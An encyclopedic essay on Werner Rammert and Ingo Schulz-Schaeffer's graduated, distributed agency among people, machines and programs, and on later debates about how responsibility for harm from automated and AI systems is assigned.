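# Werner Rammert's distributed agency and responsibility for autonomous and AI systems

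## How Rammert divides action among people, machines and programs

Distributed agency is a concept from the sociology of technology which holds that an action such as flying an airliner or paying out money arises from many activities, divided among people, machines and computer programs. The sociologists Werner Rammert, of the Technical University of Berlin, and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer developed it together. By agency (*Handlungsträgerschaft*) Rammert means the capacity to contribute to an action. He calls his approach social-pragmatist, for instance in *Doing Things with Words and Things* (2024), because it draws on the philosophers John Dewey and George Herbert Mead, who looked for the meaning of an act in practice and in the responses of others. Rammert wrote far less about blame than about these contributions, but the concept bears on responsibility because an inquiry into an accident with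 an automated system has to establish what each person and device contributed before anyone can fairly assign blame.

In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action", 2002), Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer questioned both parts of the view that humans act and machines merely function. People follow routines and unconscious drives, and much of social life results from actions whose outcome nobody intended. Machines had become harder to describe as passive tools. In a car with an electronic brake, an onboard computer comes between the driver's pedal and the wheels. Within hundredths of a second, it compares the car's speed and weight with the friction at all four wheels and issues a new command that prevents a skid. The driver, the microchips and the programs together control the braking.

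Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer asked when and how people ascribe action to something, rather than whether machines can act at all, which they considered a metaphysical question. Their precedent was Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines think with a test of whether a human questioner can tell a computer's written answers from a person's.

Attribution is the social practice of assigning an action to a particular person, organisation or thing. The two sociologists hold that it constitutes human action too, since nobody observes another person's intention directly. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, gives the example of a twinkling eye. Only the next two moves show whether it was a flirtation or a nervous tic. Either the other person winks back and the first one laughs, or both look away. Conventions of attribution also change over time. Societies once credited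 gods with powers of action that they denied to ordinary people, and European law later extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. But nobody can renegotiate such conventions at will. Most are so well established in law and everyday knowledge that people take them for descriptions of what an actor is. People still notice that they are attributing action only in borderline cases, which now include machines.

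### Three levels of agency

To compare people with machines, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer needed a definition of action that did not settle the result in advance. They took three features from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens: an actor makes a difference to a course of events, could have acted otherwise, and can usually explain the action when asked. Giddens treated these as aspects of a single concept. They admit that they went against his intention by making them separate levels, which they did because some situations don't require all three for behaviour to count as action.

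The lowest level, causality, requires only that something brings about a change. A bank clerk and a cash machine both count out notes and hand them over, and a customer who just wants the money has no reason to care which one does it.

The clerk and the cash machine respond differently to the unexpected. Suppose the customer now wants a smaller sum, and only in small notes. The clerk can oblige, while the cash machine that the authors had in mind in 2002 carries on with its program. The clerk shows agency at the second level, contingency, which is the capacity to act otherwise. An actor at this level can adjust to new circumstances, and others cannot fully predict what it will do. A ticket machine that nobody has converted to the new European currency cannot adjust and rejects the money. Some computer-game opponents could adjust and were hard to predict. The authors noted that *Counter-Strike*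 players could hardly tell programs from human adversaries.

A device's place in this ranking depends on what it does in a given situation, so a redesign can change it. By 2008, Rammert was describing cash machines that check the customer's identity and credit line, vary the number of notes, signal misuse and break off the transaction. He cited them as evidence that machines can have more agency than people usually notice.

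The third level is intentionality. A clerk who refuses a withdrawal can say that he believed the signature was forged and wanted to protect the account. An observer can similarly describe a cash machine as "thinking" that a card is stolen, but for such a simple device this adds nothing to a mechanical description. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer find a stronger case in software agents that programmers build out of "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions". Such an agent keeps a goal until it has reached the goal or found it unattainable, and keeps a commitment until it has met the commitment or the other party releases it from the obligation. Here the intentional terms define how the program controls itself. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer therefore place behaviour at the third level when an intentional vocabulary serves to steer it, to interpret it, or both.

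Agency also varies by degree within each level:

| Level | What it requires | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Bringing about a change | A brief disturbance | A lasting reorganisation of how people act |
| Contingency | Being able to act otherwise | Choice among a few preset options | Generating new options |
| Intentionality | Steering or interpreting behaviour in terms of beliefs and aims | Attribution of simple dispositions | Control and coordination through a complex intentional vocabulary |

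An official who follows a formal procedure and a program with if-else rules are both near the bottom of the contingency level, and learning software is higher. People do not always act at the highest level available to them. A clerk who hands over five 100-euro notes usually acts from routine, and starts to reflect when a problem interrupts it. Rammert suggests that only five percent of human activities involve reflected intentions, but he does not explain how to count them, so the figure is best read as an illustration.

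The third level is the model's most contestable part. Someone who thinks intention requires consciousness can accept every observation about software agents and still deny that they intend anything, because the criterion concerns how words such as "intention" are used. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reply that people also infer one another's intentions from outward signs. In a 2023 restatement, they added that human intentions are mostly far less individual than people like to believe.

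The sociologist Jan-Felix Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, uses the model but argues that shared cultural patterns cannot fully explain human action, especially when people apply a solution from a remote field. John Boyd Dunlop, for example, developed the air-filled bicycle tyre after years of working with rubber as a veterinarian. Observation can show whether technical systems can make such transfers, so Schrape's reservation fits within the model, whereas the objection from consciousness rejects the model's terms.

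### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

The clerk and the cash machine can each complete a payment more or less alone. Most actions have many contributors, and Rammert's standard example is a charter flight taking tourists to Tenerife. The most obvious contributor is the pilot, who knows the destination and commands the plane. The pilot works with a co-pilot, a radio operator and flight controllers on the ground, and in some accidents what they told one another proved critical. The airline planned the route and the departure time, and the flight would not take place without about 200 paying passengers. On the human side alone, Rammert counts four possible units of action: the individual, the team on board, the wider group spread over cockpit and control centres, and the company.

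An engineer would add the jet engines and the rudders. These contribute causally, and Rammert concedes that calling this "agency" explains little. Programs contribute more. The autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction for most of the flight, and an automatic landing system sometimes restricts the pilot's ability to intervene. The sentence "the autopilot flies the plane" is still misleading on its own, because the autopilot does nothing alone, but it makes sense as a description of one part of a larger activity.

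The flight is thus distributed across many activities, from steering to selling tickets, and across different kinds of contributors. Researchers can observe both. They can record how far the pilot can break off an automated sequence and how far the software can correct a pilot's error, much as accident investigators already do.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer follow the social theorist Steve Fuller and start with a stream of activity that is already under way. Theorists of action usually start instead with an individual who initiates something, as if out of nothing. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer then ask how people come to mark off part of the stream as an action and ascribe it to one actor. Saying that the pilot flew the passengers to Tenerife is one such ascription. It is convenient and not false, but it leaves out much of what brought them there.

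Rammert treats the hybrid constellation of people, machines and programs as the proper unit of action. Describing it means showing how the contributors are connected and how much agency each has in a particular situation. In modern aviation, he prefers this unit to the crew or the aircraft because human and technical activities depend on each other so closely that neither people nor technology could carry out the flight alone.

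### Hierarchy and framed interactivity

Rammert distinguishes two ways the same people and equipment can work together. In the first, hierarchical integration, a designer or manager splits a task into specialised functions, fixes the rules in advance and links the steps in a tight sequence. This suits mass production, where inputs are steady and the environment is stable. It also lets users treat even a complex system as a reliable means to an end.

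The alternative is framed interactivity. Rammert uses "interactivity" for relations between people and objects, and "interaction" for relations between people. In framed interactivity, the units work in parallel, with looser links and more freedom of choice, and adapt to one another within a common frame. One of his models is a study by Edwin Hutchins, a psychologist and ethnographer who observed a navigation team bringing a warship with a damaged navigation system into San Diego's narrow harbour entrance. Some of the team searched for landmarks and measured angles, while others plotted lines or corrected the figures. Hutchins found that they settled into a workable arrangement step by step, without a central plan.

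Rammert expected technology to develop toward programs that act as relatively autonomous assistants, though in 2008 he still called this mode rare. In his account, the user of such a system is neither its master nor its victim, and one has to establish case by case which of them controls the other.

### Between Latour and human-only theories

Rammert's view that machines contribute to action resembles actor-network theory, an approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour calls anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs an actor. Examples include a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down, and an automatic door closer, which does the work of a porter. Latour therefore describes people and things in the same vocabulary. Schrape observes that how an object produces its effect is secondary for Latour.

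Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer adopt Latour's definition for their lowest level only. They argue that without gradations of action, we cannot distinguish a speed bump from a program that selects among several responses, since both change what people do. They make the opposite criticism of theories that reserve action for conscious human beings. The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch argue that machines can imitate only those human actions that people always carry out in the same way. Because Collins and Kusch start from the premise that machines "can merely behave", they could never discover a machine that acts. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer think Latour's case studies tend to err the other way, making objects into actors because his theory requires it.

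The graduated model only partly escapes this criticism. It leaves open which level a particular machine reaches, but defining intentionality by the use of a vocabulary was a choice made in advance, and that choice opens the third level to machines.

In 2008 Rammert also recommended restricting the concept to advanced technologies in established hybrid constellations. For example, a mechanical brake is a passive tool, a small motor makes it semi-active, and a feedback instrument makes it reactive. He thinks ordinary mechanical language is sufficient up to about this point. Talk of agency becomes useful when the brakes of a high-speed train start by themselves after monitoring conditions inside and outside the train, or when the brakes at different wheels communicate with one another. Rammert would therefore see little point in saying that a speed bump has agency, although it does by the 2002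 definition.

### Causing, acting and being answerable

How much agency a machine has does not determine who must answer for the harm it causes. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias described a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for. He called these cases the responsibility gap, and he treated moral and legal responsibility together. In his account, a responsible person owes others an explanation of her intentions and beliefs, or is a fitting target of their resentment, gratitude, praise or censure. It is fair to treat a person this way only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.

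Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for a defective one. Learning machines disrupt this division because they change their own rules during use. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this because the system had changed its own parameters after installation.

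The lift example separates causing something, acting and being answerable, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. The lift caused the delay. It also acted, in Rammert's graduated sense, because it had several options and had adjusted how it chose among them. Being answerable means owing others an account and possibly having to bear blame or costs, and for Matthias it depends on what people knew and could control. He allows that the manufacturer might have to answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual, even though it could have done nothing about this particular delay.

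## What Rammert's own texts say about responsibility

Rammert discusses responsibility briefly, in texts mainly about action. Most of his remarks describe how courts and other people assign responsibility, usually in the legal sense of having to pay damages or face punishment. His recommendations, however, mostly concern how to divide work between people and machines before anything has gone wrong.

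### Air accidents and damages suits

The fullest statement on responsibility dates from 2002, when Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argued that researchers can observe how people and technology share the work of a flight. As evidence they pointed to accidents, after which investigators analyse the flight recorders and the parties go to court over damages. Investigators and courts establish in close detail what the pilot and the machine each did, and they examine the software, the engines, ground maintenance and air traffic control separately. Courts can then assign different responsibilities to different parties. The two sociologists write that the judgments go far beyond the usual choice between human error and technical failure.

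They do not number any steps, but their account implies a procedure:

1. Investigators trace the activities that led to the accident, including those of people and equipment outside the cockpit.
2. They compare the contributions. For example, could the pilot still have interrupted an automatic sequence, or could the software have corrected the pilot's mistake?
3. A court attributes responsibilities to the parties in the light of that comparison.

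In an invented case, an airliner runs off the end of the runway after an automatic landing. Tracing shows that the software brought the plane in too fast and that a mechanic had approved a worn brake. Comparing shows that the pilot had four seconds to take over. Neither step settles whether a competent pilot should have reacted within four seconds, or whether the airline must pay for the mechanic's mistake. To decide these questions, the court needs a standard of care and a rule of liability, which it takes from the law. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer offer neither, because they describe what courts do rather than prescribe it. They also cite no particular accident or judgment, so a reader cannot check how fine the distinctions are in real cases.

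Their wording leaves open whether software can bear a share of the responsibility. They assign responsibilities to *Instanzen*, a word they use for both people and technical devices, so a literal reading would allow it. But software cannot pay damages, and when a court finds that software failed, it normally asks about the company that made or operated it. The safer reading is that a device can help explain an accident, while liability falls on a person or an organisation.

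At the end of the same text, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer return to aviation and suggest that anyone who stops treating a flight as a human steering a machine can also develop a view of "distributed responsibilities in networks". They cite the legal scholar Gunther Teubner, who had written about the law of hybrid networks. They leave the idea for further work and do not say how large anyone's share of responsibility should be. They add that many events had until then been classed simply as "technical failure", a coarse category that a graduated concept of agency could break down. That fits awkwardly with their earlier claim that courts already made much finer distinctions. Perhaps they were thinking of public and academic discussion, where the coarse category was still common.

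They do recommend asking how much spontaneous intervention any division of activities allows, how well it holds up when something goes wrong, and how safe the whole system is. They also answer the worry that talk of acting machines means giving up human freedom, arguing that people can find the right balance between human and technical activities only if they take the agency of technology into account. This advice is useful to someone designing a cockpit, but a judge deciding a damages suit would still need a rule for determining who is liable for a badly balanced design.

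### Legal persons and guilt

In the same text, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer discuss at greater length who can count as an actor. They treat free will, the capacity for guilt and the practice of attributing guilt to individuals as cultural achievements with a history. Ordinary people gained the status of free actors only gradually, partly because knowledge of the world became open to checking, rulers increasingly had to justify their power as delegated by the ruled, and people met on markets as buyers and sellers who made their own calculations. If changed conditions produced this status, further changes could lead societies to renegotiate parts of it.

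Their evidence comes mostly from law. Associations and companies gained legal capacity in the late Middle Ages and the early modern period. Whether a company can also be guilty of a crime was still disputed in 2002. Most German criminal law scholars rejected the idea, while English and American criminal law had already adopted it.

The boundaries have moved for human beings as well. Only since its reform in the 1970s has German criminal law recognised that mental illness without an organic cause can remove a person's capacity for guilt. Before then, neuroses with no physical basis counted as varieties of human nature and did not excuse an offender. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2002 that states could no longer execute people with intellectual disabilities. Boundaries can also differ within a single legal system. In Germany, a person acquires legal capacity in civil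 law once birth is complete, but criminal law protects an embryo once it has implanted in the womb.

These examples involve several kinds of legal status, which matters when applying them to machines. Legal capacity means being able to hold rights and duties, such as owning property or owing money. Capacity for guilt means that a court can find someone at fault and punish them. Companies had legal capacity for centuries before any criminal court could convict them, and in Germany they still lacked capacity for guilt when Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote. A legislature could likewise let a program conclude contracts without making it punishable. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer do not discuss this distinction. They conclude from the example of the company only that modern societies can extend the status of actor beyond individual humans.

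Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer illustrate the limits of such renegotiation with their own profession. The idea that a text belongs to one author, who earns a reputation by it, is largely a modern invention. Scholars can know this and still rely on authorship whenever they publish, and the wish for recognition still motivates them. Conventions about machines as actors would have to become established in a similar way, and might at first differ between laboratories, workplaces, courts and everyday life. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer consider it conceivable that such conventions will take hold. They do not recommend that the law recognise machines as actors, and they warn against bold claims that every piece of technology is one.

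Their remarks on motives come closer to what it means to answer for an act. A person who has to justify an act usually gives a reason, and the two authors follow the American sociologist C. Wright Mills in saying that society supplies the acceptable reasons. For Mills, an adequate motive is "one that satisfies the questioner of an act", and what satisfies the questioner varies with the period and the kind of society. On this view, an explanation reflects the audience as well as the person giving it.

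In the graduated model, agency at the highest of the three levels, that of intentions, can rest partly on what other people ascribe to the actor. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer remark in passing that in an extreme case, such as a trial, the ascription may be evidence of the agency of the people making it more than of the person they are judging. Suppose a defendant says that he forgot a safety check, and the prosecutor infers from his messages that he did not care. If the judge agrees, then in law the defendant acted with indifference. The defendant may have contributed little to that finding, which depends on how the prosecutor and the judge interpreted the evidence.

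Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer call these considerations cursory and in need of further work. Even so, the aside complicates their use of court judgments as evidence of how people and machines share an activity. A flight recorder provides an independent check on when a pilot moved a lever but not on what the pilot intended, and a judgment about intent is partly the court's own construction. Such a judgment is not arbitrary, since a court has to give reasons and the parties can usually appeal.

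### The Cottbus lecture

On 11 July 2002, Rammert spoke at a conference on technology, system and responsibility at the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus. He left responsibility aside in the published version, *Technik als verteilte Aktion* ("Technology as Distributed Action"; Rammert 2002), despite the conference's theme. He closed by saying that the consequences for safety and risk, and for ethics and responsibility, opened a new topic that he could no longer treat there. He had only aimed to show that it makes sense to describe some modern technology as having agency and to study how activities are distributed in mixed systems.

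One of Rammert's two opening examples still raises the question of responsibility. A newspaper had reported that European aircraft makers were moving from the self-contained fighter plane to a network of satellites, aircraft and ground stations. Onboard electronics increasingly determined what a plane could do, and the balance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft was shifting. Rammert discussed how such different systems could work together, and why engineers can no longer build the technology first and fit the people in afterwards. He did not discuss who would be responsible if such a network attacked the wrong target.

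The lecture does mention the people who build these systems. Some programs ask the user to clarify a request and then decide for themselves how to carry it out, so part of the planning and interpretation moves from the user to the system. Rammert adds, in a subordinate clause, that one must of course also bear in mind the developers behind the system. The user, however, experiences the program as a partner in a conversation. Rammert's remark rules out reading distributed agency to mean that a program that acts has no makers, but he does not say there what the developers owe to anyone. Someone arguing that the developers are responsible could start from this remark, but would also have to show what they knew about the program's later behaviour and whether they could have changed it.

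Rammert also contrasts hierarchical integration with a looser arrangement in which people, machines and programs settle among themselves who does what. He thought the looser arrangement could even improve safety, because people would be more aware that no system is perfect. Adding more rigid systems can increase the risk of unforeseen accidents, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued about complex technology.

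The looser arrangement makes blame harder to assign, a problem Rammert does not mention. When a chain of command fixes everyone's task in advance, an investigator can ask who failed to do theirs. If the participants redistribute tasks as they go along, the investigator first has to find out who had the task at the time of the accident, and perhaps nobody had clearly taken it on.

### The autopilot and the pilot

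Rammert's most direct statement came a year later, in *Technik in Aktion* ("Technology in Action"). Rammert (2003) writes that the autopilot naturally has no legal responsibility for the course of the plane, but he calls this observation banal and says it leads nowhere. He was criticising philosophers who, as he saw it, kept repeating that only humans can act and paid too little attention to how technology was changing. He accepted the legal point and wanted to study what autopilots and similar programs had begun to do.

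The sentence describes the law, but it is also useful evidence of how to interpret Rammert's work. He evidently did not think, as some readers might suppose, that anyone who grants agency to an autopilot must also want to hold it responsible. He could call the autopilot a contributor to the flight and take for granted that someone else would be legally responsible.

In the same passage he notes that people do not always act with as much autonomy and responsibility as they are capable of. His examples are air traffic controllers and flight captains in a large system of people and machines. Responsibility here sounds like something a person exercises to a greater or lesser extent in a given situation, much like agency. Rammert does not say whether a captain with little room for decision should bear less blame. Anyone who thinks blame depends on control, as Matthias does, might naturally conclude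 that the captain should, but that conclusion needs a moral premise that Rammert does not state.

He is also wary of relying on ethical limits alone. He argues that theories that locate all autonomy in human beings can lead people to overestimate how well they can control technical systems through, for example, norms of technical perfection, ethical limits or political decisions. He thinks a rule that presupposes control may have little effect in a system that nobody fully controls, though he does not reject ethical rules as such.

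Rammert takes from Steve Fuller the example of patent law, which deals with distributed contributions while naming a single owner. An inventor depends on generations of earlier work and on the results of contemporaries, yet the patent goes to the person who applies for it. Rammert says the law is right to limit the patent in time, because the inventor did not bring about the invention alone. This is one of the few places where he approves of a particular way of attributing something, but it concerns the profits from a success, and he does not extend it to liability for harm. Extending it would not be simple, since ending an inventor's privilege after a set time does not compensate the other contributors, and an accident victim needs someone who will pay.

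The last part of the 2003 text contains Rammert's clearest recommendations. He wants designers to ask which distribution of activities suits a task and how much autonomy each participant should have. Engineers tend to remove opportunities for human intervention because people make mistakes, while critics of technology tend to demand as many as possible. Rammert considers both tendencies blind, and asks readers to imagine an aeroplane with an emergency brake like a train's. He calls for a balance between performance and risk, and for social scientists to take part in design rather than criticise the results afterwards. He also reminds engineers that they rearrange hierarchies and professional competences whenever they introduce a new system. These points could support an account of engineers' duties, but Rammert does not use the word "responsibility" in this part of the text.

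In his 2008 English paper, Rammert discusses who flies the tourists to Tenerife and writes that the pilot "can be made responsible for the flight" because the pilot has the power of command and control. This sentence is easy to quote out of context, because Rammert is reporting the answer he expects from humanists and social scientists. He calls it their most plausible answer, then immediately raises doubts about the pilot as a lone actor by pointing to the crew, the controllers and the airline.

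Those doubts concern who performs the action. Rammert never returns to who is responsible for it, so the passage neither endorses nor rejects the pilot's responsibility. He later mentions that an automatic landing system sometimes prevents the pilot from intervening. The pilot then has less command and control, which weakens the reason Rammert gave on the humanists' behalf. The pilot could still bear some responsibility, since he may have chosen to engage the system or failed to monitor it.

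Early in the paper, Rammert explains why he leaves such matters aside. He writes that the traditional contrast between free human action and forced machine movement may help to separate morality from causality, but that researchers should not apply it to questions about empirical change and its practical consequences. This recommendation about research method leaves room for a moral distinction between people and machines, but stops researchers from using that distinction to decide in advance what a study of a cockpit will find.

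Rammert also describes a system in London that helps to assign liability, combining video cameras with pattern recognition, databases and programs that send out payment notices. Without it, the authorities would need many police officers on the street and clerks in offices. He uses the example to show how much agency such equipment can have. He does not ask who should be held responsible when the system sends a notice to the wrong person, although wrongly holding that person liable would itself be the harm.

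### The power to shape technology

By 2019 Rammert counted researchers, companies, regulators, protest movements and users among those who shape the products of computing, along with the laws and technical structures left by earlier decisions. He concluded that, because action is distributed in this way, people can hardly attribute the form of a technology, or the consequences of that form, to single actors any more. He did not propose a rule for dividing the responsibility.

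One of Rammert's cases was a 1990s program for ranking patients waiting for a heart transplant. Doctors had previously kept the order in a card index and could move a patient forward after discussing the case. Patients could not see how this worked, but the doctors followed unwritten rules of fairness. The programmers needed explicit rules, such as how much a patient's age should count or whether a member of parliament could jump the queue. The clinic could not agree on such rules, and the ranking system failed. A surgeon who had helped develop the program kept using it to check his own decisions for gaps and errors. Used this way, the program contributed to the choice of patient, but the surgeon still made it. Rammert uses the case to discuss power and does not address the surgeon's liability.

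Rammert also warned that learning systems can gradually take over setting goals and controlling outcomes, without any conscious intention to do so, while the people in charge lose the knowledge they would need to intervene. This amounts to a recommendation that people watch for the point at which they hand over control merely for convenience.

In 2002, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote that court judgments divide responsibility much more finely than the usual split between human and technical failure. This seems to conflict with the view that individual actors can hardly be singled out, but the two claims may fit different cases. A plane crash has a date, a flight recorder and a limited number of parties, whereas a computer system develops over years through decisions that often go unrecorded. Rammert does not draw this distinction himself, but he asks for a closer analysis of who has the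 power to shape a technology in each constellation.

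## Arguments over whether shared agency means shared responsibility

If people and machines bring about an outcome together, it seems natural to conclude that they share responsibility for it. The inference has three steps:

1. A hybrid constellation of people, machines and programs brought about a harmful outcome.
2. Whatever contributes to an outcome is responsible for it, in proportion to its contribution.
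3. The members of the constellation therefore share the responsibility, and the machines may bear part of it.

Rammert's model describes how people and devices contribute to an action, which supports the first step. The second step is a moral or legal premise that must come from outside the model.

The premise is also doubtful, because people can contribute to harm without being to blame for it. Suppose a passenger presses the stop button on a bus, and a cyclist runs into the back of the bus as it brakes. The passenger contributed to the collision but is not to blame. An inspector who approved the bus without checking its brake lights, which were broken, may deserve most of the blame despite doing much less that day.

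The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility require more than a causal connection between a person and an outcome. They also require knowledge and freedom, conditions much like those of Matthias. Rammert's contingency level relates to freedom, but none of his levels covers what someone ought to have known or done, which is why the inspector is to blame.

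A defender of the inference from shared agency to shared responsibility could tie responsibility only to the highest level of agency, intentionality, which would exclude the stop button. But in the 2002 model, a program can count as intentional because of the vocabulary used to steer or interpret it, even if it doesn't understand that it has harmed someone. The defender would still have to show that this kind of intention is enough for blame.

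In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Janina Loh discusses F. Allan Hanson's unusually direct inference from shared agency to shared responsibility. Hanson reached it by a different route from Rammert's, drawing on Andy Clark, Donna Haraway and John Law. He argues that if an action needs both human and nonhuman participants, the agent must consist of all of them. He imagines two people who plan a murder. One chases the victim into the street, where a car runs the victim over. Hanson holds the "extended agency" of people and car jointly responsible, rather than the car by itself. He adds that such an agency must include a human being, because only a human being supplies the will.

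Loh objects that this last condition brings back the individualism that Hanson set out to overcome. The objection is strong. If human will makes the death a murder, the car is the means the two people used to kill their victim, and it is hard to see what holding the car jointly responsible adds.

### A case that does build on Rammert

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), the sociologist Cordula Kropp and the child psychiatrist Tobias Renner cite both Rammert and the 2002 text he wrote with Schulz-Schaeffer. They use "co-agency" to mean that people and machines produce an action jointly, and that each side shows both purposive and automatic behaviour. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had suggested something similar in their text, where they wrote that artefacts could "co-act" and human actors "co-function".

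Kropp and Renner illustrate the idea with a boy they call Noah, whose story condenses observations from clinical research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Noah learned to wash his hands to protect his family, and over the next few years the habit became a compulsion. His therapists now offer him a wristband that measures skin conductance and variations in heart rate, and alerts him when his stress rises. They hope it will help him between weekly 45-minute sessions. His father worries about dependence on a device whose workings nobody has fully validated.

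Neither Noah nor his therapists fully control what happens, because Noah cannot always resist the compulsion and the therapists depend on sensor data whose processing they barely understand. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility is inherently distributed and that nobody can attribute it to separate actors, human or digital.

This conclusion goes further than the case supports. Limited knowledge and control may reduce each person's responsibility, but this does not show that the network is responsible for the rest. Perhaps nobody is to blame for some of the harm. Kropp and Renner also use a formula in which a person or an organisation bears responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network does.

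Their argument works better for duties that people take on in advance. Kropp and Renner use "accountability" for answering afterwards and "responsibility" for what someone should do to bring about a good result. In this sense of responsibility, the clinic can decide who checks the wristband's readings and whom Noah's parents should call when it seems to be wrong. Kropp and Renner observe that participants in poorly coordinated networks know too little about one another to take responsibility. Rammert's model is meant to show who does what, and knowing this would help the clinic assign these duties.

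### Loh's responsibility network

Loh's own account starts from what it means to answer for something. The sun melts candle wax, but nobody can ask it to explain itself, so calling it "responsible" is only a metaphor. For Loh, responsibility always involves norms and requires someone who can respond to them. She divides responsibility into five elements and illustrates them with a stolen book. The last column of the table shows the same elements for an invented car accident.

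| Element | Question | Stolen book | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who answers? | The thief | The driver |
| Object | For what? | The theft | Ignoring a request to take the wheel |
| Authority | To whom? | The judge | The court |
| Addressee | On whose account? | The book's owner | An injured cyclist |
| Normative criteria | By what norms? | The criminal code | Traffic law |

The scheme shows why "Who was responsible for the accident?" is often too broad a question. If the object is the sale of a car whose warnings come too late, the subject is the manufacturer. The driver and the manufacturer are then responsible for different things, and one may be fully responsible without reducing the other's responsibility.

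Loh argues that a subject of responsibility must have the ability to communicate, autonomy (which includes knowledge of the consequences and some influence over them) and judgement. Since people have these capacities to different degrees, she concludes that responsibility also comes in degrees. This resembles Rammert's graduated agency, but the two scales measure different things. A program that generates new options has a high degree of contingency in Rammert's model, but it has hardly any responsibility in Loh's sense if it cannot discuss whether its choice was justified.

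Loh uses a distinction by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen to place robots on her scale. A machine is an "operational" moral agent if it is somewhat sensitive to values but remains under the control of its designers and users. It is a "functional" one if it can itself assess and respond to moral challenges. Loh considers the experimental robot Cog a borderline case. After many attempts, Cog learned to push a toy car only from the front or the back, because the car did not roll when pushed from the side. She compares calling Cog responsible to calling a very young child responsible.

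Loh ranks automated driving systems as merely operational because they do not learn. In a German version of her argument, published in Berr and Franz's collection *Zukunft gestalten* (2019), she adds that there are good reasons for limiting their autonomy in this way. This part of her account is dated, since developers now train driving software on large amounts of recorded traffic, although a car does not usually keep learning by itself on the road. By her criteria, more learning would raise a car's rank, but it would not enable the car to justify itself to an injured cyclist.

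When some participants lack the capacities for responsibility, Loh uses the idea of a responsibility network. She takes the term from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser and notes that he had not defined it precisely. In such a network, several parties carry different responsibilities, each to the extent that it has the necessary capacities. One party can have several roles, as the subject of one responsibility and the authority for another.

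Loh's main example is road traffic, which involves drivers, car owners, manufacturers, programmers, driving instructors, lawyers, pedestrians and the general public. Nobody can answer for road traffic as a whole, so she divides it into smaller objects of responsibility. These include travelling safely and quickly from one place to another, preparing children and young drivers for the moral demands of traffic, and designing pleasing roads and pavements, which is an aesthetic responsibility. Each has its own norms and its own people to answer to.

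Loh thinks an automated driving system can be an object in this network, because someone has to answer for how it works. It might also be an addressee, since an addressee does not need the capacities of a responsible person. It cannot be a subject, because several humans are better qualified for that position. Loh therefore accepts that responsibility is distributed but assigns none of it to the machine.

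The network makes responsibility gaps less likely, since an investigator who finds nobody answerable for one thing can look for someone answerable for another. If nobody could have foreseen a particular swerve, for instance, the manufacturer can still answer for how it tested the car. Loh also holds that designers and users bear the responsibility if a machine lacks the necessary capacities. This does not follow from the network alone. Designers can communicate and judge, but Loh's conditions also include knowledge of consequences and influence over them, and the designers may have had neither. She needs a further rule to make them answerable anyway, such as the rule that those who put a risky product on the road must bear its unforeseen costs.

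In an earlier chapter, *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems*, Janina Loh and Wulf Loh (2017) had come closer to Rammert's unit of analysis. They treated a self-driving car and its driver as a hybrid system that can assume a shared responsibility, distinct from that of the engineers and others in the network. But they concluded that in dilemmas where every available manoeuvre harms someone, the responsibility must fall on the driver, as long as the car has a driver.

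These ideas sound like the "distributed responsibilities in networks" that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer mentioned in 2002, but *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* does not cite Rammert in any of its 123 references. Loh reached the question independently, through the philosophy of responsibility, and her network is better understood as a possible supplement to his model than as a development of it.

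### Starting from the person who needs an answer

In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and Loh are less satisfied with the five elements. They do not cite Rammert either. They argue that applying the traditional concept of responsibility starts with looking for a subject with the right properties, and fails when none can be found. They count network, hybrid and distributed responsibility among the moderate revisions that do not solve this problem, because they still depend on the traditional definition. This criticism appears to apply to Loh's own network.

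Coeckelbergh and Loh propose starting from the other person, as the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas did. For Levinas, meeting someone in need places a demand on me before I have thought about whether I am the sort of being that can be responsible. From Latour they take the idea that the "other" need not be human. People can represent things that cannot speak and voice concerns on their behalf. People could then be answerable to a machine. Coeckelbergh and Loh are unsure whether a machine could itself be responsible, and say they are exploring this approach rather than defending it.

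The approach replaces the question of whom to blame with the question of who should respond, and its answer is that each person should begin with herself. An engineer who hears that her company's delivery robot has knocked someone down can take responsibility by stopping the fleet and visiting the injured person, even if she could not have foreseen the accident. Her response may be admirable and useful, but it does not establish that she was at fault. If five engineers each wait for another to respond, the approach offers no way to choose between them. Coeckelbergh and Loh acknowledge the related limit that an ethics of personal encounters does not easily extend to global or collective problems.

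### What the person who delegates has to answer for

After 2002, Schulz-Schaeffer continued to work on how people attribute action. In *Zugeschriebene Handlungen* ("Attributed Actions"), he writes that someone who treats an event as an action has to identify both its meaning and the actor it belongs to. He matches these two tasks with two modes of attribution, to reasons and to causation, and adds that both can affect what counts as a single action.

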